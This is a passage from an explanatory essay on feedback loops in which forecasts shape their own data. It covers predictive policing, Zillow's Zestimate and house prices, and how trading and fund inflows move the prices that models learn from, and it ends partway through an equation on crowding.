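*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random and sent police to the ten regions that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the team removed the feedback.

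### Reports that do not depend on patrols

Police databases also contain crimes that residents report. Ensign and colleagues added these to the urn, so that both districts gain balls for reported crimes wherever the officer goes. Let $w$ be the weight of patrol discoveries and $1-w$ the weight of reports, with discovery rates $d_A$ and $d_B$ and reporting rates $r_A$ and $r_B$. A's long-run share of the balls, $x$, then solves

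$$w(d_B-d_A)x^2 - \big[w(d_B-d_A)+(1-w)(r_A+r_B)\big]x + (1-w)r_A = 0.$$

The table gives the results when reports and discoveries have equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate.

| Crime in the two districts | True share of the district with more crime | Its share of patrols, discoveries only | Its share of patrols, discoveries and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Depends on luck and old records | 50% |
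| 10% and 11% chance per visit | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, 2.82 and 3.69 incidents a day | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error entirely. In these examples, though, they remove most of it, and all of it when crime is equal.

The assumption that reports reflect crime accurately is the weak point. If the two districts had equal crime but residents of A reported it twice as often, A would end up with two-thirds of the patrols, even if reports were given little weight. Correcting the patrol records would not fully solve this, because the distortion comes from the reports.

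Reporting rates vary between places, and this can skew crime forecasts even without a feedback loop. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, based a simulation on survey data about crime victims in Bogotá. Forecast hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where people reported more, including some with only medium crime.

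A police force can look for differences in crime reporting between areas without knowing the true crime rate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

### Comparing forecasts with older methods

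Police have long sent patrols to places with many recent crimes. This practice, called hot spots policing, can create the same loop without sophisticated software. Semsar and colleagues compared it with PredPol's algorithm in a simulation based on Baltimore's crime records. Each simulated day, the method being tested assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so $k$ officers there detected it with probability $1-0.5^k$. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The method then used the recorded crimes to assign officers the next day.

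Over 300 days, PredPol's algorithm had the highest average accuracy in seven of eight settings and the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' shares of police in five. But with PredPol, inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings. It grew in six with a hot spot method that used one month of data, and in three with one that used a longer history. So an algorithm that is fairer over 300 days could become less fair later.

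The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's algorithm shifted police attention towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it shifted attention towards White ones in most settings. The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime there is, so it can measure the distortion a feedback loop adds but not the distortion already in the records.

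### Evidence from police departments

The best-known field evidence on bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map marked with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from PredPol's algorithm or from a human analyst, and the officers did not know which.

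*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial composition of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts chose them. Of the Black, Latino and white people arrested, 86.6% were Black or Latino on algorithm days and 86.2% on analyst days. Total arrests in the police divisions studied did not differ significantly either.

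Arrests within the boxes nearly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's more accurate forecasts, because recorded crime in its boxes was also about twice as high. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. But this comparison uses police records to measure crime. If extra police attention had increased both arrests and recorded crimes, the ratio could have stayed the same.

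The trial also could not detect a loop that builds up over months. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so any distortion in the records would have affected both sets of forecasts. The analysts also chose hot spots, so equal results do not show that either method was unbiased. Brantingham and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place. Brantingham and one of his two co-authors, Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

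A runaway loop is less likely in this case because the algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police mostly learn about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be justified for systems trained on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue, as in Lum and Isaac's drug example. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), another controlled experiment, also reports that extra patrols at predicted hot spots did not lead to excessive arrests of minorities during the study.

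The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. This figure alone does not show that the software did worse than an analyst would have, because a particular crime is rare in any one small area during a single shift.

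Plainfield's police said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. The records are therefore close to *passive data*, meaning data gathered while nobody acts on a model's outputs. The records are useful for judging the forecasts because the software had not sent any patrols that could deter crimes or discover extra ones. For the same reason, they contain no evidence about what happens when police follow the forecasts for years.

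To find a feedback loop in practice, researchers would need to know which forecasts officers acted on, and police departments rarely share that information. The Markup's earlier investigation covered 38 cities and found that the forecasts disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The Markup asked the departments for patrol data, but only Plainfield provided more than one day's worth. Even complete patrol logs would not show the true crime rate, so researchers would also need victim surveys or randomly assigned patrols.

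### Decisions by police and governments

The Los Angeles Police Department stopped using PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show whether the software reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. According to *What Works in American Policing*, a July 2026 overview by the US think tank R Street, stand-alone forecasting products have largely receded. SoundThinking took over the customers of PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, and includes forecasting in a wider set of police software. R Street recommends that police adopt such tools only with caution, independent validation and regular audits for bias.

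There is also little evidence on whether the forecasts reduce crime. R Street cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime. It also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found only six that met its strictest standard.

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, where researchers have studied the feedback loop most closely. In the United States, forecasts about people remain in use. As Techdirt's *predictive policing* page recounted in September 2026, the news site 404 Media found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units learned from the results of those stops,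 they would have the same problem as in the urn model, because police can find contraband only in cars they stop.

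## House-price estimates that influence the prices they learn from

A published estimate of a house's price can change the price itself, whereas a crime forecast can change which crimes the police record without changing how many crimes people commit. Zillow, the leading American property website, publishes an estimate called the *Zestimate* for 116 million homes. Owners and buyers can see it before they agree on a price, and Zillow's model later learns from that price.

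According to Zillow, the model is a neural network that uses county and tax records and data from hundreds of listing services and brokerages. When an owner lists a home for sale, the model also uses the listing. Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*, which announced an update in June 2019, describes the updated model as the first version to use the listing price (the owner's asking price) directly.

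The estimates follow listing prices closely. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. The average estimate for the Pittsburgh homes that came up for sale was $223,000 before listing. The owners asked for $253,000 on average, and the average estimate then rose to $249,000.

Owners also pay attention to the estimates, even though some are far off. In 2016 Spencer Rascoff, then Zillow's chief executive, sold a house in Seattle for $1.05 million, and days later its Zestimate was $1.75 million. Urban@UW's *zillow and redfins guesswork has changed how we see prices* (2020) reports the sale and quotes the real-estate researcher James Young, who says an online estimate "sets expectations". An owner may fix on the figure and expect an appraiser to agree with it.

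### How much prices follow the estimate

Estimates and prices would rise and fall together even if nobody looked at the estimates, because both depend on the house. To find out whether the estimates influence prices, researchers need estimates that change while the houses stay the same. Zillow's updates to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019 happened to produce such changes.

Suppose a new version adds more to the estimate for a second bathroom. The estimates for all two-bathroom homes then rise at once. Buyers are unlikely to have started valuing second bathrooms more in the same week, so if the owners of these homes suddenly ask for more, the estimate is probably the reason. Fu and colleagues applied this reasoning to the three updates, using a long list of home characteristics.

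They found that a 1% higher estimate before listing led owners to ask for 0.733% more. When they used only homes listed within about a month of an update, where the method is most trustworthy, the figure was 0.579%. Buyers responded less, with a 1% higher estimate raising the sale price by 0.081% for a given listing price. This result rests on only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require owners to disclose sale prices. Without the June update, the effect fell to 0.054% and was no longer statistically significant.

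Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, studied the same three cities with a different method. After an update, Zillow sometimes recalculates its past estimates. Malik and Manzoor compared the estimate shown when a home was listed with the recalculated estimate for the same date, and treated the difference as an accidental error. They matched homes whose estimates had been too high by this measure with similar homes whose estimates had been too low. The estimates in the two groups differed by 14.2% on average, and the sale prices by 2.22%, so sale prices moved about 15% of the way towards the estimate. The share was about half for homes worth around $50,000 and about a tenth for homes worth around $500,000.

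The two figures are compatible because the 15% includes any effect the estimate has through the listing price, while the 0.081% excludes it. The results for listing prices are harder to reconcile. In Malik and Manzoor's data, listing prices differed by only 1.4% between the two groups, which implies that owners moved their prices about 10% of the way towards the estimate. Fu and colleagues found that owners moved them 73% of the way.

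Malik and Manzoor's method would overstate the influence of Zillow's estimates if the old algorithm captured something true about a house that the new one missed. The difference between the two estimates would then help predict the sale price even if nobody had seen it. Fu and colleagues' method fails if tastes happened to change when the algorithm did.

### Why an error in the estimates fades

Whether errors last depends on the loop's gain, the share of an error that survives one full turn of the loop. Estimates can therefore influence prices without making errors last. Fu and colleagues simulated the loop using the effects they had measured, and their equations can be used to trace one error through a turn.

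Suppose that without the Zestimate, owners in an area would list every home for $408,000 and sell it for $400,000, and that every estimate is $40,000 too high.

| Step | Calculation | Amount above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before listing | | $40,000 |
| Listing price | 0.733 × $40,000 | $29,300 |
| Estimate after listing | $40,000 + 0.565 × $29,300 | $56,600 |
| Sale price | 0.081 × $56,600 | $4,600 |
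| Next estimate for homes not yet listed | Average of the listing and sale prices | $16,700 |

Before taking the average, the simulation lowers listing prices by 2%, because owners usually ask for slightly more than they get. In the simulation, 0.565 measures how strongly an estimate responds to the listing price. For a listed home, the error at first grows from $40,000 to $56,600. But the error hardly affects sale prices, which make up half of the data for the next estimate.

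The error that remains is $16,700, so the gain is 16,700/40,000, or about 0.42. If $g$ is the gain and $e_0$ the original error, the error after $n$ turns is

$$e_n = g^n e_0.$$

The next errors are therefore about $6,900, $2,900 and $1,200. With a gain of one, as in the policing urn, the error would stay at $40,000 on average.

This calculation gives listing and sale prices equal weight and treats each turn as a single event. In the full simulation, about five of 10,000 homes came up for sale each week, and many took months to sell. After Fu and colleagues raised all the estimates by an average of 20%, prices took about 60 weeks to return to normal. Errors that differ from home to home matter less, because they partly cancel when the model averages over many homes. When the researchers added errors that averaged zero, average prices did not change significantly.

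The simulation leaves out the possibility that a high listing price may raise the sale price directly, for example because buyers bargain down from it. In the data, homes with a 1% higher listing price sold for 0.939% more. Some of that difference must arise because better houses both list and sell for more. But even if the listing price caused the whole difference, the gain in the example would be about 0.75. The error would still shrink toward zero, though about a quarter of it would remain after five turns, compared with about 1% at a gain of 0.42.

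Malik and Manzoor's measurements point to a weaker loop. When the average sale price of the comparable homes shown on a home's page rose by 1%, the home's estimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%. If sale prices then move 15% of the way towards the estimate, the loop's gain is only 0.10 to 0.12. For the cheap homes, where prices moved halfway towards the estimate, the gain would be at most about 0.42.

Fu and colleagues also looked for lasting errors in real prices, using the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the US government declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, some homes already had a listing price but no buyer. The researchers compared these homes' sale prices with their listing prices, adjusting for the type of home and area and for the usual pattern in 2019, to measure whether each ZIP code had been lucky or unlucky in the first weeks of the pandemic. If the loop preserved such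 accidents, prices should have stayed higher for homes listed later in the lucky ZIP codes.

In May and June, listing prices in the lucky ZIP codes were about 4% higher than in the unlucky ones, and in July and August about 5% higher. By November and December the gap was about 2%, which was not statistically significant. The gap in sale prices also faded. The margins of error are wide, however, and listing prices in November and December could have been anywhere from about 3% lower to 8% higher in the lucky ZIP codes. The test also had no similar market without a Zestimate for comparison, so it cannot show whether the loop slowed the recovery.

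### An error that looks like accuracy

Even if errors fade, the loop can make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Zillow measures accuracy by comparing estimates with sale prices, because it cannot observe what a home would have sold for if nobody had seen its estimate. Those sale prices are self-referential data, since they partly reflect the estimates.

Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 without the estimate, the estimate is $440,000, and the sale price moves a share $w$ of the way towards it. The measured error is then

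$$\text{measured error} = (1-w) \times \text{original error}.$$

| Share of the way the price moves ($w$) | Sale price | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.15 | $406,000 | $34,000 |
| 0.5 | $420,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.9 | $436,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $440,000 | $0 |

The estimate was $40,000 too high throughout. A held-out test would not reveal this, because buyers and sellers in the new sales would have seen the estimates too. Someone could also mistake a drop in measured error from $34,000 to $20,000 for an improvement in the model, when people have only come to trust it more.

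The $4,000 is the right figure for a seller who wants to know how close the final price will be to the estimate, as long as people keep using the estimate in the same way, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know how well the model judges what buyers would pay without its help. Malik and Manzoor argue that a market will not sustain a price based on a shared error indefinitely, so they treat the difference between the sale price and what buyers would have paid without the estimate as a short-run error in the price. This is their reply to the objection that a home is worth whatever someone pays for it, and that the estimate has therefore become correct.

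If Zillow knew $w$, it could correct its error rate. At $w$ = 0.15, a measured error of $34,000 corresponds to 34,000/0.85 = $40,000.

### When confidence and reliance feed each other

In Malik and Manzoor's model, $w$ is not fixed, because people rely more on an estimate that seems accurate. Let $s$ be the typical error of people's own valuations and $m$ the error rate that the website reports. People weigh the two sources by their apparent accuracy:

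$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}.$$

As people give the estimates more weight ($w$), sale prices move closer to the estimates, so the measured error ($m$) falls, which raises $w$ again. In Malik and Manzoor's example, people misjudge million-dollar homes by $10,000 and the estimates are initially off by $20,000. When the website starts to show the estimates, people give them a weight of 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. The measured error falls to $16,000, and people raise the weight to 0.28. This continues until the weight is 0.5 and the measured error is $10,000, even though the model has not improved.

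The process does not always stop there. If $m_0$ is the measured error before anyone saw the estimates, then $m = (1-w)m_0$. Putting this into the formula for $w$ shows that the process can settle below full reliance only where

$$w(1-w) = \frac{s^2}{m_0^2}.$$

The left side is never more than 1/4, so if the original error is less than twice people's own, no such point exists and the weight rises to one.

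| Measured error before anyone saw the estimates | Final weight on the estimate | Final measured error |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.13 | $26,200 |
| $20,000 | 0.50 | $10,000 |
| $14,000 | 1 | $0 |

These figures assume that people's own error is $10,000 and that the model's underlying accuracy stays the same. The best of the three models ends up with the most misleading error rate, because people trusted it more from the start. If people rely on a model completely, its reported error is zero whatever its estimates are.

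Malik and Manzoor do not expect this to cause a general housing bubble, because the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Like Fu and colleagues, they expect an error in an individual estimate to fade, since buyers and sellers have other information. The two groups disagree about whether the estimates' reported accuracy becomes inflated and leads people to rely on them too much.

The two questions are connected because reliance affects the gain. As people give the estimate more weight, sale prices correct less of its error, and at full reliance they correct none. Malik and Manzoor suggest that homes of one type in one neighbourhood could then stay overpriced until sellers could no longer find buyers and people stopped trusting the estimates.

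The measured reliance of 15% is far from that point. Malik and Manzoor attribute this to the many people who still ignore the estimate or give it less weight than the paper's formula implies, so they regard full reliance as a possible future. They found that reliance varied with the width of the price range Zillow shows beside each estimate, which supports the idea that people respond to reported confidence. However, they say their data support the model's assumptions but do not confirm its mechanism.

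Malik and Manzoor also point to a major update in June 2021. After it, the average range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's estimated value, even though the average gap between estimates and sale prices fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. They think Zillow may have been correcting ranges that were too narrow. That is plausible, but ranges can be too narrow without any feedback loop.

In a 2022 version of their paper, Fu and colleagues suggested that people adjust their confidence in the Zestimate to the market outcomes they observe. This would protect them from an estimate that sale prices contradict, but not in Malik and Manzoor's model, where sale prices have already moved towards the estimates. There, people would need to know how much of the agreement between prices and estimates came from their own reliance on the estimates. Even then, according to Malik and Manzoor, the measured error could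 remain too low, although it would no longer increase people's reliance.

### Testing an estimate that nobody saw

Zillow publishes separate error rates for homes on the market and homes that are not. In July 2025, the median error was 1.83% for homes on the market, meaning half the estimates were within 1.83% of the sale price. For other homes it was 7.01%. In Pittsburgh the two rates were 2.39% and 11.37%, and in Denver 1.22% and 4.89%.

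The first rate uses the last estimate before the sale. Sacramento Appraisal Blog's *two things to understand about zillows accuracy rate* (2019) gives the example of a home listed at $380,000, with a Zestimate of the same amount, that sells for $350,000 after several price cuts. If the Zestimate fell with the listing price to $350,000, its measured error would be zero, even though an owner who had planned around the original estimate would have expected $30,000 too much.

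The second rate is for estimates that do not use listing data. A home that is not for sale has no sale price to compare with its estimate. Zillow explains elsewhere that the usual test for automated valuations therefore compares estimates from before the listing with the final sale prices.

The gap between 1.83% and 7.01% does not measure the feedback loop, because a listing price helps predict the sale price for other reasons too. It reflects information that public records lack. An owner who has renovated a kitchen will ask for more, and an agent who has walked through the house may know that the roof leaks. The listing price is also where bargaining starts, so it would help predict the sale price even without that information. The loop can still contribute to the gap if the owner based the listing price on an earlier Zestimate.

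The measured reliance gives a rough estimate of the loop's contribution. If sale prices move 15% of the way towards the estimates, a measured error of 7.01% corresponds to an original error of about 7.01/0.85, or 8.2%. The loop would then lower the measured error by a little over one percentage point. The two published rates are more than five points apart, so most of that difference probably comes from the listing price's other connections with the sale price. For cheap homes, where reliance was about 50%, the loop could cut the measured error to half of the original error.

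For each listed home, Zillow could also test an unpublished second estimate that ignores the listing price. This test would still not be completely separate from the loop, because owners could see the public Zestimate before listing their homes, and both estimates would learn from sale prices that earlier Zestimates may have influenced. For a cleaner test using passive data, Zillow could hide its estimates for randomly chosen homes and compare them with their sale prices.

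Malik and Manzoor see practical problems with this. Buyers might wonder why a particular home had no estimate, or look up the estimates for its neighbours. Zillow would also have to deny some owners a service that others get. Another option is to add small random errors to some estimates and see how far prices follow, which would measure $w$ directly. The algorithm updates did this by accident, but owners might object if Zillow did it on purpose. Malik and Manzoor also doubt that Zillow has much reason to correct its error rate, since an estimate that seems accurate attracts visitors and advertising.

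Zillow's existing practices may weaken the loop without measuring it. Fu and colleagues found that estimates far from a home's listing price were more likely to be missing from the website after the home was listed. In their simulation, hiding such estimates made prices return to normal sooner. But if Zillow also leaves the hidden estimates out of its accuracy figures, those figures will overstate the model's accuracy. Zillow says it does not delete Zestimates and withholds them only when it has too little data about a home.

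### What buyers and sellers gain

An estimate can help people even if it distorts prices slightly. Malik and Manzoor illustrate the trade-off with a painting worth $100. Without an algorithm, people's valuations range from $80 to $120, and after discussion the painting sells for between $96 and $104. If everyone gives half weight to an algorithm that values it at $110, the valuations range from $95 to $115 and the sale price from $103 to $107. People disagree less and can settle on a price sooner. But they now share a $5 error from the algorithm, which discussion can't correct the way it can correct their separate mistakes.

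Which effect is larger depends on the market. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) summarises a study of 4,027 homes in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods by Runshan Fu, who also worked on the feedback study, and four colleagues. They estimated that the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by an average of 4.36% and buyers' surplus (what a home is worth to its buyer minus what the buyer pays) by 5.94%. Sellers became less likely to accept too low an offer, and buyers found homes that suited them better.

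The estimates were less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, but sellers there gained more (4.78%, compared with 4.21% in richer ones) because they had been less certain about prices beforehand. Buyers still got a higher surplus on 73% of the homes that the Zestimate overvalued, while sellers made a higher profit on only 44% of the homes it undervalued.

Nobody can observe what would have happened in Pittsburgh's housing market without the Zestimate, so the researchers estimated it with a model of how buyers and sellers behave, fitted to the data. The estimated size of the gains depends on that model, but the study gives a reason not to judge the Zestimate by its effect on prices alone.

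### Zillow's losses from buying homes

Zillow also bought and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. In November 2021, it announced that it would close the business after heavy losses. According to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, Zillow's algorithm was badly wrong about the market. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said at the time that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

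That explanation is about reselling homes, which requires predicting what they will sell for months later, after repairs, whereas the Zestimate estimates a home's value today. According to *Zillows home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*, even the Zestimate had a median error of 6.9% at the time for homes not on the market, or $34,500 on a $500,000 home.

Errors of that size can cause losses even without a feedback loop. Suppose a company offers $20,000 too much for half the homes in a city and $20,000 too little for the other half, so its average error is zero. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. This is another effect of selection, and it could have contributed to Zillow's losses, though the press reports do not establish that it did.

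Neither study of the Zestimate's influence connects the losses to the feedback loop. Malik and Manzoor expected a company like Zillow to profit from the loop as a buyer of homes, because it could price them well and spread its risks over hundreds of sales. A strong loop might also have reduced the losses, since buyers would have paid prices close to Zillow's estimates. At 15% reliance, an estimate $40,000 too high would have added only $6,000 to the resale price.

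## Trading models and funds that move the prices they study

A trade moves the price of a share even if nobody knows the reason for it, whereas a Zestimate can affect the price of a house only if buyers or sellers pay attention to it. When an investment firm's model predicts that a share will rise and the firm buys, the purchase pushes the price up. That rise enters the data the firm later uses to judge and retrain the model, so the data combine the effect of the firm's own trading with any price change that would have happened anyway.

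### How a purchase moves a price

*Price impact* is the change in price that a trade causes. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $30.00, the cheapest shares on sale cost $30.02, and the next cheapest cost $30.04. If someone buys all the shares at $30.02, the lowest asking price becomes $30.04. The midpoint between this price and the highest offer to buy rises from $30.01 to $30.02, although nobody has learned anything about the company. Other traders may also suspect that the buyer knows something, and raise their own prices.

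Traders usually split a large order into small pieces. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) explain in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* that as a trader buys, the price rises quickly at first and more slowly later, roughly with the square root of the amount bought. Once the buying stops, the price falls part of the way back. They tuned a simulated market to a theoretical curve of this shape. For an order that takes ten minutes, the curve implies that 41% of the peak impact on the price remains ten minutes after the last purchase, and 21% after fifty minutes.

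A backtest normally replays past prices as if the strategy's own trades would not have changed them. Noble and colleagues used their simulator to measure how much this assumption matters. One strategy traded on a signal that did predict prices. Without price impact, its profits rose with the number of shares it was allowed to hold. With price impact, its profits levelled off or fell beyond a certain position size, because the extra trades moved the price enough to use up the signal's advantage. In a test of a faster strategy, other people's trades always moved prices, and the researchers switched only the strategy's own impact on and off. Leaving it out overstated the profits, especially for larger positions.

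Unlike selection and leakage in backtests, this problem arises even when the signal is real and the past prices are correct, because those prices come from a market in which the strategy was not trading.

### Funds that raise the value of what they hold

Price impact can also make a fund look successful. When investors put money into a fund, it typically buys more of everything it already owns, in the same proportions. If these purchases push prices up, the fund's existing holdings gain value. In *Self-Inflated Funds*, van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2025) measure this effect in US funds, whether or not they use AI.

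Suppose a fund holds $50 million in each of two companies. Investors trade $90 million of the first company's shares a day, but only $10 million of the second's. The fund receives $1 million and spends half on each company, or 0.56% of a day's trading in the first and 5% in the second. If buying 1% of a day's volume raises a price by 0.1%, the first company's share price rises by 0.056% and the second's by 0.5%. The fund's existing holdings are worth about $278,000 more, a return of 0.28% that comes entirely from its own purchases.

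A fund that divided its money in proportion to trading volume, 90 to 10, would have bought 1% of a day's volume in each company and gained 0.1%. Van der Beck and colleagues count only the excess over this, here 0.18%, as *self-inflated*. In symbols,

$$\text{self-inflated return} = \theta \times f \times I, \qquad I = \frac{A}{V}\left(\sum_n \frac{w_n^2}{v_n} - 1\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of price impact (0.1 in the example) and $f$ is the inflow as a fraction of the fund's assets (1%). The quantity $I$, which they call fund illiquidity, depends on the fund's assets $A$, the total daily trading volume $V$ of its holdings, each stock's weight $w_n$ in the fund, and each stock's fraction $v_n$ of that volume. In the example, $I$ is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 − 1, or 1.78.

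A small fund has a low $I$ because its purchases are small. A huge fund that tracks a broad index also has a low $I$, because it holds companies roughly in proportion to how much people trade them. Inflows to such a fund can still raise the whole market, but the definition of $I$ excludes this effect because people who buy an index fund intend to bet on the index.

A fund could avoid much of the effect by moving into more heavily traded shares as it grows, but few shift much. When a fund's assets grew by 1%, its tilt towards thinly traded shares fell by only about 0.075%.

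### Separating the fund's own effect

A fund's inflows and returns can rise together even if the inflows don't move prices, because investors may buy the fund on a day of good news about its holdings. Van der Beck and colleagues therefore compared funds that received similar inflows but differed in illiquidity. They used daily records from 2017 to 2024 for 1,146 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which disclose their holdings every day.

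Returns rose steadily with inflows among the least liquid funds, but among the most liquid they were about the same on days of heavy inflows and heavy outflows. Most of the estimates imply that buying 1% of a day's volume raises a price by 0.05% to 0.1%, in line with earlier studies that used other methods.

The comparison would be misleading if investors in illiquid funds were better informed, because their purchases would then coincide with good news more often. When the researchers tested this by adjusting separately for a fund's size and for how thinly its holdings traded, the main estimate fell only from 0.084% to 0.066%, which is reassuring but not conclusive because the inflows were not randomly assigned.

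The researchers used an estimate of price impact, together with each fund's inflows and illiquidity, to calculate the inflated part of its return. They included the effect of purchases by other funds with the same holdings. They call the rest of the return "fundamental", though it includes luck, risk and industry trends as well as the manager's skill.

Investors did not seem to distinguish between the two parts of a fund's return. A return of 1% attracted additional inflows of about 0.9% of the fund's assets, most of them within 30 days. When the researchers separated the parts, 1% of fundamental return attracted about 0.75% and 1% of inflated return about 1.8%. The response to inflated returns disappeared when the researchers replaced those returns with random numbers of the same spread. People who buy illiquid funds, which often follow fashionable themes, may react more strongly to any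 recent gain, so the larger figure for inflated returns need not mean that investors prefer them.

These figures give a rough estimate of the loop's gain. In the example, an inflow of 1% produces an inflated return of 0.18%, which attracts a further inflow of about 0.31%, so the gain is about 0.3. The average index ETF has an illiquidity of 0.27, which gives a gain of about 0.05. The gain would reach one at an illiquidity of about 5.7. The most illiquid ETF in the study averaged 8.3, but the calculation overstates the effect of such large purchases because impact grows more slowly than the amount bought. A runaway loop is therefore possible only for a few extreme funds, though a weaker loop could affect many. Mutual funds with an illiquidity above one managed $3.9 trillion in 2024.

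### What happens to inflated funds later

Inflated funds did clearly worse over the next three years, but not over the next three months. Van der Beck and colleagues looked at US mutual funds that had beaten the market by at least 50% in a year. Among these, funds with illiquidity one standard deviation higher returned on average about 5 percentage points less per year over the following three years. Thin trading alone, past inflows and past returns did not explain the difference. The sample has only 193 observations, because few funds do so well.

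Stocks in which inflated funds held large stakes also tended to fall over three years. For example, the technology ETF ARK Innovation owned 12% of the manufacturer Proto Labs, whose share price fell from $216 to $50 during 2021 while investors withdrew money from the fund.

It is less clear how soon the inflated part of a return starts to disappear. An earlier version of *Self-Inflated Fund Returns* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2025) reported that about half of the impact reversed within five to ten days. The December 2025 version found no significant reversal in the first 20 days. The earlier version also describes an unnamed fund whose price quadrupled between March 2020 and August 2021 and then collapsed. Its holdings were worth 20 times the daily trading in those shares, so an inflow of 1% meant buying 20% of a day's volume.

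A model trained on such returns can make the same mistake as the investors, because the data contain one return per day and no label for its cause. Suppose a model learns that funds holding small biotechnology companies do well, and its users put money into those funds. The next returns will include the effect of that money and seem to confirm the model. If the effect lasts for months, a held-out test on next month's data will seem to confirm it too.

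Simonian (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* that such a loop could even start from a chance pattern, though he does not measure the effect. Firms that search the same data with similar models may pick the same worthless signals, and their purchases will push prices in the direction the signals predicted. He also expects a limit, because the further prices move from what companies are worth, the more other traders can earn by betting against them. Share prices are tied to something other than traders' forecasts, because companies eventually pay out cash, find a buyer or close.

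### Why past prices cannot show the effect of trading

A firm might hope to find out from historical data how its model will perform once it starts trading. In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) proves that this is impossible in general, even in a very simple market:

$$Y = \mu(H) + \beta A + \varepsilon.$$

$Y$ is the next price change, and $H$ is everything the forecaster knows beforehand. $\mu(H)$ is the expected change if the forecaster does not trade, $A$ is the size of its trade, $\beta$ is the effect of each unit traded, and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable noise.

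If the forecaster has never traded, $A$ and therefore $\beta A$ were always zero. Past data can reveal $\mu(H)$, but they look the same for every value of $\beta$. For example, suppose a price has risen by an average of 2% after a certain signal. A firm now forecasts a 2% rise and buys one unit whenever the signal appears.

| Effect of one unit ($\beta$) | Average rise in past data | Average rise once the firm buys | Forecast |
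|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 points | 2% | 0.5% | 2%, too high |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2%, correct |
| +1 point | 2% | 3% | 2%, too low |

A positive $\beta$ means that buying carries the price further in the predicted direction. With a negative $\beta$, buying uses up part of the expected gain, for instance because the buyers drive up the price they pay and leave less of a rise to come. For a forecast equal to $\mu(H)$, the average squared error after the firm starts trading is

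$$\sigma^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The past data determine $\sigma^2$ but not $\beta$, however many years they cover.

These are passive data, like the crime records from Plainfield, and they cannot show how well a forecast will do after someone acts on it.

Data from a firm that already trades on the signal may not help either. If the firm always buys one unit after the signal and the price then rises by 3%, the price could have risen by the full 3% without the purchase, or it could have risen by 2% and the purchase added the other 1%. Schmitt compares this to the *reflection problem*, which the economist Charles Manski described in 1993. Researchers who see only outcomes cannot separate a group's influence on its members from the members' influence on the group.

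### When many traders use the same forecast

*Crowding* occurs when many traders act on the same signal, and it can reverse the ranking of two models. In Schmitt's example, the signal $H$ has an average of zero and a variance of one. If nobody trades on it, the outcome is $H$ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. One model forecasts the full $H$, and a cautious one forecasts only a quarter of it. If $c$ is the fraction of the signal that a model forecasts and $\alpha$ the extent to which traders adopt the model, the outcome becomes

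$$Y = H - 1.35\,\alpha\,c\,H + \varepsilon,$$

where 1.35 is the strength of crowding. The model's average squared error is then

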